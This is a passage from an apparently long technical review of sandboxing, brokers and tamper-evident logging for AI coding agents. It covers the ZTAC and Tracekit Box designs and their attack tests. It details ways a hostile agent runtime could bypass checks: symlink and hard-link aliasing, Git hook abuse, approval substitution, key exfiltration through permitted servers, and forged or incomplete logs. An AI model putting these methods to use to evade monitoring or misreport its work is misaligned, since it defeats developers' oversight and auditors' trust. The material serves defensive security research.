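The record has to come from outside the sandbox, since a hostile harness could attribute its own files to the user. The tag that macOS adds does come from outside, but it works only if the file can hold it and the program about to run the file checks it. A simpler method is to copy the project before the job, compare the folder with that copy afterwards, and treat every difference as the agent's work. This is reliable only if the developer doesn't edit the same folder during the job, so the agent should work in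 its own copy of the project.

Any such record can also become useless when the files move. Once a developer commits the agent's changes and a colleague downloads them, the colleague's computer may have no sign that an agent wrote them. NVIDIA similarly notes that a poisoned hook in a repository can affect everybody who clones it.

#### Reviewing the patch before it reaches the host

For the example job, the most dependable arrangement is to let the agent work on a separate copy and give the developer only a patch. A program outside the sandbox creates the patch by comparing the agent's files with the original, and somebody reviews it before any tool on the host opens the result. Like a clone, the patch leaves out the repository's local Git settings, so the Codex attack through those settings would fail. A hook or task could reach the host only as a changed file in the patch.

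A program can do the first part of the review by holding back any patch that adds an executable file, a symbolic link or editor settings, and passing the rest to a person. Tracekit Box, a design that records an agent's compliance with policy, makes this decision for each file. The test suite in Zero-Trust Agent Cells replays incidents like these and can show whether such a filter would have caught them.

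This arrangement is less convenient for the developer, who can't watch the changes appear in their own editor or run the program at once. They have to review even unfinished work before trying it. They also need a viewer that doesn't run anything from the project, such as the code host's website, which displays the patch without opening the project on the developer's computer. A reviewer can still miss a harmful line in a long patch, especially in a generated file that nobody normally reads. For the example job, the patch should contain a few changed lines and one new dependency, so an unexpected settings file would be easy to spot.

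## Zero-Trust Agent Cells: a design for a compromised agent runtime

Several of Pillar's attacks worked because a tool checked one thing and used another, as when Codex approved a Git command by its name and ignored its options. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, treats such cases as one design problem and proposes Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC) to solve it. In ZTAC, a program outside the sandbox receives each of the agent's requests for a file, program or network connection, and works out what the request would actually affect before deciding whether to allow it.

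### The cell and the broker

A cell is one agent's sandbox. The adversary controls the model, the agent runtime (the harness and the tools it runs) and all other code in the cell. It can create files and links, rewrite repository settings and send any request.

The broker is the program outside the cell. The cell's Seatbelt profile leaves one way out, a local socket to the broker. When the agent runs Git or Python, the broker starts that program in a second sandbox, with rules it generates from the same policy.

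The trusted computing base consists of the broker, the small cell launcher, the libraries they use, and the macOS kernel with Seatbelt. The design also relies on the people who write the policy and review requests. It guarantees five properties, each with a limit.

| Property | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The cell reaches files, programs and the network only through the broker | A flaw in Seatbelt or the kernel |
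| The broker accepts only fresh requests with a registered cell's signature | Which program in the cell sent the request |
| The broker acts on the same object that it authorised | Changes by programs outside ZTAC, such as the developer's editor |
| An approval covers one request, one object and one use | Whether the reviewer judged the request well |
| Nobody can alter the broker's log without leaving evidence | An effect whose final entry the broker failed to write |

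ZTAC also makes no promise about what the agent hides in permitted network traffic, or about whether the code it writes is harmful.

### One file write in six stages

Suppose the agent in the example job has found the bug and asks to save a new version of `src/dates.py`. The request goes through six stages:

1. Authenticate. The broker checks that the request has a valid signature from this cell and is not a copy of an earlier one.
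2. Resolve. The broker follows the path, including any symbolic links, to the file that the write would change. If no file exists there yet, it notes that instead.
3. Decide. The broker applies the policy to the file it found. An ordinary source file in the project needs no approval, whereas an editor task does.
4. Gate. If the policy requires approval, the broker holds the request until a person answers. This one passes straight through.
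5. Execute. The broker logs that it has authorised the write, checks that the file is still the one it resolved, and replaces it.
6. Record. The broker logs the result, signs the entry and sends the cell a receipt.

If `src/dates.py` were a link to the developer's shell start-up file, a check of the requested path alone would treat it as a source file in the project. ZTAC would find the real destination at the second stage and refuse the write at the third.

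In the fifth stage, the check and the replacement are two separate system calls, so another program could swap the file between them. ZTAC prevents this by handling one request at a time and forbidding the programs it starts from creating other processes, which might keep running afterwards. Neither rule applies to the developer's editor, so someone who edits the same folder while the agent works can weaken the guarantee.

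### What a signature identifies

Each cell signs its requests with a private key, and the broker checks the signatures with the matching public key. The signature covers the request's parameters, so changing them in transit invalidates it. Each request also contains a timestamp and a nonce, a value the cell uses only once. The broker refuses any request that is more than 30 seconds old or repeats a nonce. The nonce stops anyone from resending a request within those 30 seconds, and the time limit lets the broker delete old nonces. The broker keeps its list of nonces on disk so that a restart doesn't make old requests usable again.

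The runtime needs the private key to sign requests, so a malicious package in the cell can read the key too. A valid signature therefore identifies the cell but is no evidence that the runtime is uncompromised. The signature still lets the broker keep one cell from using another's approvals. OpenAI's Artifactory could not tell sandboxes apart this way because many shared a credential. ZTAC could not rely on the socket alone to identify a cell, because any program running as the same user can connect to it.

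Stronger hardware does not remove this limit. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) use attestation, a signed report from the platform about the software a virtual machine started with. They point out that the report does not prove that the agent is honest or that the software remains uncompromised.

### The gap between names and objects

A request contains names, such as a path, a command or a folder, and the computer acts on the objects those names lead to, such as the file at a path. An attacker who can create files and links can make a harmless name lead to a dangerous object.

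| Kind of name | What the check sees | What the computer acts on | ZTAC's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | A file called `cert.txt` | The secrets file it links to | Apply the rules to the real file |
| Command arguments | A Git command that normally only reads | A file that one of its options overwrites | Refuse such options and restrict what the program can write |
| Repository settings | A routine status check | A helper program named in the settings | Override the settings and block programs from outside Git's own tools |
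| File for another tool | An ordinary write in the project | A command that the editor runs later | Recognise the file and ask a reviewer |
| Approval | The request that the reviewer saw | A file or change substituted afterwards | Resolve the request again before using the approval |

Sometimes the name starts pointing to a different object after the check, which is called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that researchers publish work on such flaws, on sandboxes and on access control separately, and rarely cite work across these fields. Commey tests defences from all three fields together.

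The broker can follow a symbolic link to its target, but a hard link is a second name for the same file and doesn't point to the first. Seatbelt matches paths, so a rule for one name of a secrets file doesn't cover the other. The broker therefore refuses to start any program while any file in the project has more than one hard link. It does this even when the links are harmless, such as those in a repository cloned from a local folder, and the search for them takes longer as the project grows.

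The broker sets Git's repository location explicitly, so Git cannot discover a repository that the agent has planted. It also overrides 14 settings that could start helper programs or open connections. But a repository can define helpers under arbitrary names, so no fixed list can cover them all. The kernel blocks these helpers when Git tries to run them.

For other tools, ZTAC looks for the file that makes a tool treat a folder as special, whatever the folder's name. This would have caught Pillar's renamed Git directory. ZTAC still needs a rule for each type of file, and has them only for editor tasks, agent hooks, a key file in Git repositories and Python interpreters in virtual environments. No rule can cover the tests and build files that the agent has to edit, so patches to those files still need review.

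ZTAC leaves one similar gap open. It checks the host name in a network request against the allowlist but does not check the IP address that the name resolves to. If an approved name resolves to a machine on the internal network, the broker connects to it. Checking the resolved address and then connecting to that same address would close the gap.

### Approvals for one object and one use

ZTAC's policy requires approval for commits. When the agent in the example job asks to commit its fix, the broker stores the request and shows the reviewer the resolved operation, why the policy requires approval and the agent's stated intent. If the agent asked to read `config.txt`, and that file were a link to the secrets file `.env`, the reviewer would see a request to read `.env`.

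The broker ties the approval to the cell, the tool, the exact parameters and the resolved object. For a commit, the object includes the current branch and the staged changes. The agent then resubmits the request, and the broker resolves it again and compares the result with what the reviewer approved. If a malicious package has staged a backdoor in the meantime, the approval no longer matches. An unused approval expires after ten minutes.

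The stated intent never authorises anything, because a hostile runtime can state any intent. It can help a reviewer understand an honest request, but Commey concedes that it can also persuade them to approve a harmful one. A reviewer should therefore judge the resolved operation first and treat the intent as an unverified explanation.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) shows a risk of permissions that cover only the command. In a test of Claude Code, the user's settings permitted one exact commit command. Wang had planted a hook in the repository that staged every changed file before a commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit that the permission did not mention, although no one had tried to mislead the model.

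Wang then built a signed token that ties a permission to details such as the agent, session and tool. The token stopped helper agents from using the main agent's permission, which they had done in 18 of 19 runs. It barely affected the commit problem, which still occurred in 8 of 20 runs, because the approved command had not changed.

ZTAC prevents this case by turning off Git's hooks. Binding the approval to an object deals with changes made before the command runs. When Commey tested approvals tied to the exact request but not to the object, two more attacks succeeded. One redirected a link after approval, and the other staged a backdoor.

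This protection does not cover every Git operation. The binding omits some branches and the unstaged files, so approving a merge or a rebase does not guarantee that the result uses the revision the reviewer saw.

The broker's signing key also has to stay out of the agent's reach. In Wang's prototype, the key was in a file that the agent could read. ZTAC keeps its broker's key and the stored approvals outside the cell, and attempts from the cell to read the key or forge an approval failed.

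### The 74 attacks

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks on a small Python project. The scripts apply the substitution test by sending requests that a hostile runtime could send. No model takes part, so a model's refusal cannot make a defence look better than it is.

The test checks the attack's effects and ignores what the cell reports. An attack succeeds if, for example, a decoy secret appears in a server's log, a file outside the project changes, or an unapproved commit appears in the repository. If the attack plants a file for another tool, the test then runs Git or the planted Python interpreter, as a developer would. For editor tasks and agent hooks, it checks only that the harmful file is in place.

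The comparison includes two simpler designs. The first is an allowlist of paths, Git commands and hosts. The second adds a sandbox around each command, modelled on those in existing products. Sandboxed commands can read anything but write only to the project and a temporary folder, and have no network access. Neither design confines the agent itself.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Allowlist lost | Allowlist and command sandbox lost | ZTAC lost | ZTAC held for review |
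|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files for other tools | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Request protocol | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct, avoiding the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

All 74 attacks succeeded with no defence, so a blocked attack reflects the defence and not a broken script. The suite includes replays of ten public incidents, among them several of Pillar's findings. Of these ten, ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

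The comparison slightly favours ZTAC. The simpler designs have no signed requests or bound approvals, so they automatically lose the 11 attacks on those features. Without those attacks, the allowlist with a command sandbox still loses 45 of 63. Commey also tested a model of the commercial products rather than the products, which may have protections the model lacks.

Both attacks that beat ZTAC sent a secret key to a permitted server, one in encoded form and the other in two halves. ZTAC scans outgoing requests for patterns that look like keys, but this catches only careless leaks. Commey included the two attacks to show where the guarantee ends. A working agent would always have a permitted server it could leak data to, because it has to send text to its model. One remedy is to keep sensitive data and outside connections in different cells. ZTAC can give each cell different tools, but all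 cells that share a broker have the same permitted destinations.

The 14 attacks held for review count as contained because the simulated reviewer never answered. When Commey removed the approval stage and let sensitive requests run, 18 more attacks succeeded. A reviewer who approved everything would have about the same effect, so about 20 attacks would succeed against ZTAC instead of 2. People tend to approve most requests, as Claude Code's users did. ZTAC's reviewers would see the real file or command, which makes a bad request easier to spot, but Commey did not study how well people judge these requests.

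### Which defences stopped the attacks

Commey also removed other defences, one or two at a time, to see which attacks would succeed. The cell's own sandbox made the second-largest difference, after the approval stage. Without it, all ten direct attacks succeeded. The agent could then, without asking the broker for anything, read the developer's SSH key, cut entries from the log and approve its own commit.

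Another seven attacks succeeded when the sandbox for Git and Python kept the agent inside the project but no longer protected sensitive files there. This broke Lampson's rule of transitivity, because a Python script could read the secrets file even though the agent would have needed approval to read it directly.

The distinction between names and objects, the idea in the paper's title, had a smaller measured effect. Five more attacks succeeded when the broker applied its rules to the requested name instead of the real file, and two when approvals were no longer tied to an object. One attack is in both groups, so the distinction accounted for six of the 74 attacks in these tests.

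That is probably an underestimate, because removing one defence has no effect if another stops the same attack. In one attack, a leftover process swapped a folder for a link while the broker was reading from it. ZTAC had two defences against this. It checked that it had opened the authorised file, and it forbade programs from creating processes. The attack failed in all ten trials when either defence was in place, and succeeded in all ten when both were missing.

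### Eight flaws in the prototype

While building the test suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing attacks had missed. One was an ordinary bug that broke Git's display of changes. The other seven were gaps between names and the objects they refer to, which ZTAC is designed to close. The tested version fixes all eight.

Two flaws affected approvals. At first, an approval covered only the request, so an attacker could redirect a link or stage more changes after the review. The folder swap was also a real flaw in an early version. A script could also write a file in an ordinary folder and then rename the folder to a protected name. Changing the capitalization of a new file's name avoided a rule, although the editor would later treat the two spellings as the same. A hard link let a program read a secrets file without approval. A specially chosen file name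 could add rules to the sandbox profile, because ZTAC copied the name into the profile without marking it as data.

Commey deserves credit for publishing these flaws, which are also a good reason not to read too much into the score of 2 out of 74. Earlier versions of the suite missed holes in the prototype, and Commey reports that extending the suite kept turning up new aliases, so the final version may well miss some too.

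ZTAC's own trusted code is small, as Anderson required, but its 3,164 lines still had seven security flaws of the kind its author was looking for. The design also trusts the libraries and the macOS kernel, which contain much more code.

### Cost in lost work and time

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with 8 approval prompts. It did worse on whole workflows, completing 4 of 7, because one refused step stops the workflow. The three failures involved a virtual environment, a build that starts other programs, and a commit that includes unstaged changes. Both simpler designs completed every operation and workflow.

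The ban on creating processes is the most serious restriction, since build tools and package managers routinely start other programs. Commey explains that allowing this safely requires a guarantee that every process ends when the request does, which Linux control groups can provide.

In the example job, the agent could edit the code, run tests that stay in one Python process and make a reviewed commit. But programs that the broker starts have no network access, so an ordinary package manager could not download the new package and Git could not push the branch. The developer would have to add broker tools for these steps or do them outside the cell. Commey tested ZTAC without a real harness, and adapting one means replacing its tools with calls to the broker.

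*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in six existing harnesses. Turning on network isolation reduced the share of attack goals achieved from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of task requirements met by 24.5 percentage points. Nearly all of that loss came from requirements that needed the network.

Zhu and colleagues found allowlists much more useful than Commey did. Command allowlists in the six harnesses reduced attack success by 48.1 points and completed work by only 1.5 points. The difference makes sense because Zhu and colleagues tried to mislead a real model, and many of the commands it attempted were not on the list. Commey's scripts were written with knowledge of the list and exploit what it permits. An allowlist can therefore be useful against prompt injection but still be a poor defence against a hostile runtime.

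ZTAC's delays are a smaller problem than lost work. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds at the median, including about 3.6 for authentication, most of which is spent saving the nonce to disk. A thousand file reads would add about four seconds to a job, which is little compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. The spawned programs that Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC than without it.

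Sharing one broker among many cells would be harder. The broker handles one request at a time, so a long test run in one cell holds up all the others. Small file reads rise only from about 200 a second with one client to 300 with several.

### How far the results carry

Commey designed ZTAC, wrote the attacks and predicted their outcomes; Claude and Codex helped build the software and the evaluation. If Commey overlooked an attack route, probably neither the defence nor the tests cover it. Zhu and colleagues reduced this risk by having at least two other researchers reproduce and audit each task. ZTAC's code and raw results are public, so others can repeat the tests, but new attacks by people who did not build the system would be more informative.

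The results are better evidence of how the designs compare than of how many attacks ZTAC would stop in general. The same attacks defeat the simpler designs, and the removal tests show which defence stops which attack. The 97% figure can't be generalised to all attacks, because the 74 attacks tested are not a random sample of what an attacker might try.

The prototype runs only on macOS, through a Seatbelt interface that Apple has deprecated, although commercial agents also use it. A Linux version would need a different way to protect sensitive files, because Landlock can grant access to a folder but cannot exclude particular files inside it. Commey has not built that version, and the results may not apply to hosted sandboxes, which often run on Linux.

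ZTAC is also only as secure as the kernel it shares with the agent, and Commey did not test Seatbelt for escapes. Abdollahi and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who controls the entire operating system in the agent's virtual machine. Airlock enforces the rules from a second virtual machine, and the hardware isolates the two machines from each other and from the host. This design fits the strictest threat model better, but it requires special processor features. In tests on a development board, data moved between the two machines 51% to 70% more slowly than between programs in one machine.

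Airlock doesn't prevent the misuse of permitted services either, so a secret could still leak through ordinary traffic. But the two designs could be combined. Airlock already serves the agent's files from the machine that enforces the rules. A broker like ZTAC's could run on that machine and resolve each name there, out of reach of an attacker who controls the agent's kernel.

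## Tracekit Box: a record of policy compliance that the agent cannot write

ZTAC's broker records each operation in a log that the agent cannot reach. Such a log can also help a developer convince others, such as a customer or an auditor, that an agent kept to the rules. Suppose the rules for the example job let the agent contact only the package registry and the model provider, and forbid changes to the build pipeline. When the agent finishes, its summary ends with "policy passed".

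*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that gives the developer better evidence of policy compliance. A program outside the sandbox decides what may leave it and signs a record of each decision.

### Why the harness's own log is not enough

A "policy passed" message from the agent is an unverified claim, like an exit code. A completed checklist or full session log looks more convincing, but the agent writes those too and can omit, change or invent entries.

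Sealing the log does not expose false entries that the harness itself writes. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding harness. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. They then made Aider write a false log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because nobody changed the log after Aider wrote it.

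Logs can also be incomplete when nothing is hostile. SWE-agent, a research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the log was missing replies for this or a similar reason. The rest of the log looks orderly, so even a careful reader would find the gaps hard to notice. When Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 logs in one place, the best of three models recognised 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Panels of three people recognised 37%.

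None of the 16 agent frameworks examined in the Tracekit Box paper keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A language model examined the frameworks, but a model from another vendor reached the same conclusion.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures and hash chains on the agent's own entries cannot support a claim of compliance. In the example job, the harness's log lists two connections, both permitted. Those may have been the only connections, or the agent may also have sent the source code to a stranger's server and left that connection out of the log. Both histories would produce the same log with the same valid signatures. A rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict on both, and "compliant" would be wrong for the second.

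The remedy is a second log, written by a component that the agent does not control and that every relevant action must pass through. In a hypothetical case, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's signed log is valid and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The mismatch does not prove that the agent broke the rule, because a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account. Zhao therefore allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable.

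A breach is easier to prove than compliance. One forbidden connection in a reliable record is enough to prove a breach, but supporting a claim of compliance requires evidence that no connections are missing from the record. Zhao assumes that an agent may omit actions but never invents them. The strictest threat model also drops that assumption, since a malicious package could write a false violation into the log to discredit the harness. The outside record is then needed to establish breaches as well as compliance.

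### The example job in Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The virtual machine can exchange data with the host only through three channels: one for commands, one for outgoing connections and one for receiving start-up settings. It cannot make its own DNS queries, so code inside it cannot use them to leak data, a problem Docker had to fix.

A background program on the host, the daemon, serves these channels. It asks a separate program, the signer, about each command, connection and returned file. The signer applies the policy and signs the decision. Nothing in the virtual machine can reach the signer.

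The program that receives commands inside the virtual machine is also untrusted, because it runs beside the agent and an attacker could replace it. The daemon limits the size of the program's messages, parses them strictly and checks every path. The record labels facts that depend on the guest's messages as untrusted.

**Commands.** The developer starts the agent with a command on the host. The daemon sends the signer the exact command line, the folder and the environment variables, and passes the command to the guest only if the signer allows it. The agent then starts the package manager and the test runner itself, and the signer receives neither command. Ghosh concedes that a script that runs a hundred commands may leave only one command record. Even that record proves only what the host requested, since a hostile guest can run something else and return any exit code.

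**Network.** The request for the new package goes to a proxy on the host. Because the registry is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up the registry's address, rejects it if it is internal, queries the signer and then connects to the address it checked. This closes the gap that ZTAC left. If the package's install script tries to reach an unlisted host, the proxy queries the signer, then holds the connection for up to two minutes while it waits for a person on the host to approve or reject it. The proxy doesn't look up the hostname before that decision, because the lookup itself could carry data out.

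**Secrets.** The virtual machine holds only a placeholder for the model key, as with Docker's credential broker. Whenever the proxy adds the real key, it records the key's name and the destination, which Docker's log did not do. It also records attempts to send the placeholder anywhere else, in traffic it can read.

The proxy records the host, path, status and size of each request to the model provider that it can read. It doesn't count tokens, so the developer still needs a model gateway to check the bill.

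**The returned patch.** The virtual machine receives a copy of the project without its Git folder or recognised credential files, so the agent can't push a branch in the usual way. When the job stops, the daemon saves a patch that the developer can apply to the real project. The signer decides on every file before the daemon writes any. Changes to the build pipeline, Git's settings files or the editor's tasks also need the developer's explicit consent. The developer then pushes the branch and opens the pull request from the host.

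The published list of sensitive files includes VS Code's tasks, but not AGENTS.md or the hook settings that Cursor ran in Pillar's tests. Pillar's criticism of lists of file names applies here too, so a person still has to review the patch.

If the signer stops responding, the daemon refuses all further commands and connections. If the daemon can't save a record that a reviewer would need, such as one showing that a key was used, it stops the virtual machine and tries to record the loss. Otherwise a reviewer couldn't tell whether an action never happened or just wasn't recorded.

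### What tampering each mechanism reveals

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a signature commits the signer to the entry but doesn't prove that the action happened. A hash chain reveals deleted entries that separate signatures would miss, because the entry after the deleted one no longer matches the one before it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for agents that design genetic material, notes that somebody who controls the log can still rewrite it from any point and recompute all the later fingerprints, or cut off the end and leave a shorter but valid chain. To detect either change, an outside party has to hold the latest fingerprint and the number of entries.

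A Merkle tree makes this easier. It combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, so the outside party can store just the root. An auditor can also check that an entry belongs to the log without seeing the others. The tree for Tracekit's demonstration log had 5,978 entries, and proving that an entry belongs takes at most 13 other fingerprints.

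An outside witness signs or stores the root at intervals. Tracekit supports witnesses on other machines. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, instead publish to a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They group entries into batches and publish one value for each batch:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*, *R*ₜ₋₁ is the value published for the previous batch, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is the fingerprint function. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches. Publishing 100,000 entries in batches of 100 costs about $2.30. The blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute had not agreed on a witness beforehand. If they had, Bindschaedler and colleagues say a shared log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

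| Tampering | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Somebody without the key edits an entry | The signature |
| Somebody without the key deletes or reorders entries in the middle | The hash chain |
| The key holder rewrites the log or cuts off its end | A witness, for entries that its last stored root covers |
| The key holder shows two auditors different logs | A witness that both auditors consult |
| The writer omits an action or records a false one | None of these; only another record of the action |

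Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the full system on synthetic workloads, and it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, as the mathematics predicts. They explicitly exclude completeness from their claims, and they warn that once an attacker controls the recording machine, nobody can vouch for the entries it writes afterwards.

### Intact, complete and acceptable

When a job ends, Tracekit Box exports its records as a file that anyone can check offline. A successful check shows that nobody has changed the records since the signer signed them.

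The file alone can't show that its records are complete. The records of the exits are complete because the virtual machine has no other way out. Tracekit's verifier does not account for this, so it labels network activity as merely reported and processes as not covered. A reader has to trust that the records came from a real Tracekit Box with the stated settings. There is also a stated exception to completeness. If the proxy refuses more than 20 connections a second under its own rules, it counts the rest without describing them.

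Ghosh claims both properties, but doesn't claim that the agent's conduct was acceptable. In the example job, the record can show that the agent contacted only the registry and the model provider, and that the signer allowed no change to the build pipeline. It can't show that the agent kept the source code private, because data can still leak through a permitted destination, as with ZTAC. The proxy can read only the destination on most encrypted connections. The developer can configure the proxy to read more of this traffic, but it would still have to recognise a leak. Compliance with a rule against deleting files inside the sandbox is also undecidable, because deletions there don't pass through an exit.

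A claim of compliance therefore has to match what the record covers. Zhao recommends fixing four things before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and the rule for deciding. For the example job, the developer could claim that all connections in this job complied with version 3 of the network policy, according to the proxy's signed records. This claim is much narrower than "policy passed", but an auditor can check it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging but doesn't specify which records settle a particular claim, so the parties have to decide that themselves.

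### Tests of Tracekit Box

All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed on a real virtual machine on 26 October 2026. They confirmed, for example, that the guest had no network card, that the proxy refused an internal cloud address, and that it blocked a key's placeholder in the wrong part of a request. Each check covers only one representative case, so a variation could still get through.

Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to find mistakes. The 15 fuzz tests produced nine findings, six of them in the proxy, and all have since been fixed. The most serious was that the proxy could add a real key to a request that might go to a website other than the approved one. The record would have named only the approved website, and the integrity checks would not have caught the error.

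The demonstration run contains 102 signed records: 46 decisions, their 46 results and 10 others. The decisions cover 7 commands and 39 connections. One connection waited for an approval that nobody gave, and the proxy refused an attempt to reach the internal cloud address before asking the signer. The run shows what a record looks like but provides little evidence about how agents behave, because a person typed the commands. Ghosh has not yet tested the system with a capable agent that is trying to get out, or measured how much it slows a job down.

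Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of code, of which roughly 3,100 belong to the untrusted guest program. The other 22,500 or so lines don't include the signer or Firecracker, yet they are about seven times the size of ZTAC's trusted code, in which Commey found seven security flaws. Not every line supports every guarantee, but the code is again too large to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to test completely.

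### Who could forge a record

In this first version, the signer has to run on the same host as the daemon. In every published run, it also used the same user account, so any other program under that account could have signed false records. The verifier marks these runs as having only development-level assurance. If the signer had its own account, only that account and the host's administrator could forge records. A witness on another machine, which the demonstration run did not have, would reveal records that were rewritten later, but not records that were already false when signed.

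The shared account also makes an escape from the virtual machine more damaging. Firecracker runs as the daemon's user, without the extra confinement its developers provide, so an attacker who broke out could probably reach the signing key and approve held connections. Ghosh plans to add the confinement and to allow a signer on another machine. A remote signer would protect the key, but it would still rely on the daemon to report what happened at the exits.

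Records from other organisations can help check the host. Dai and colleagues logged everything that passed between a harness and its model, and compared that log with the harness's own in both directions. Using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They then retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, which matched their log exactly. For the example job, the developer could compare Tracekit's connections with the provider's and the registry's records, which an attacker who controlled the developer's host could not alter.

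A second part of the method, recording the exit codes of processes, is less suitable for a fully hostile sandbox. Dai and colleagues used it to expose all 11 cases where a harness gave the model a false test result. But if a malicious package has falsified the exit code, an accurate log will still contain the false code.

### Build provenance and hardware attestation

SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, has a similar rule for software builds. It sets requirements for provenance, the kind of signed record that genuine Nx releases carried. At its highest build level, the environment that runs user-defined build steps must not have access to the signing key. The build platform must also generate or verify the record's contents, with a few exceptions such as the hashes of the finished files.

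Tracekit Box applies the same separation to an agent's job, but Ghosh assumes that the job is hostile, whereas SLSA's highest build level aims to ensure that a well-intentioned build runs securely. SLSA also doesn't cover a compromised build platform or assess the quality of the code. Provenance can therefore show which pipeline built a package and from which source, but if that source contained a harmful change, the provenance would be just as valid.

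Red Hat, which sells platforms for running agents, argues for recording provenance in the sandbox layer, below the program that runs the agent loop. It says the sandbox can be a neutral observer, so its record deserves more trust than the program's record of itself. The sandbox is neutral towards the agent, but it isn't fully neutral if the same company operates both. That company may want a clean record as much as the agent's vendor does, so an auditor would still need evidence from outside the company.

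A recorder can also collect more detail than Tracekit Box does. Red Hat says OpenShell, an open-source sandbox for agents, produces an event for every connection, file access and system call. Those events could answer questions about deleted files that Tracekit Box's records cannot. But in a microVM, the guest's own kernel handles most system calls, so they aren't visible to the host. A monitor inside the guest could report them, but Ghosh rejects that approach because an attacker with root access could stop the monitor or feed it false information.

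Hardware attestation could fill a different gap by proving that a record came from a real Tracekit Box. The processor measures the software as it starts by calculating its fingerprint, then signs the result with a key that the software can't read. An auditor could compare the fingerprint with that of the published daemon and signer. A draft SLSA track for build environments already includes measurement of SLSA's build agent, the platform's program that runs the build from inside its environment. For Tracekit Box, measuring the host's programs would be more useful, since the design doesn't trust the guest's programs.

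As with Airlock, attestation shows only which software started. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the daemon, the start-up fingerprint stays the same, and even a newly dated report would still contain it. Attestation also doesn't make the measured software correct. A genuine copy of the proxy from before the fuzzing fixes would have passed attestation but could still have recorded the wrong destination for a key.
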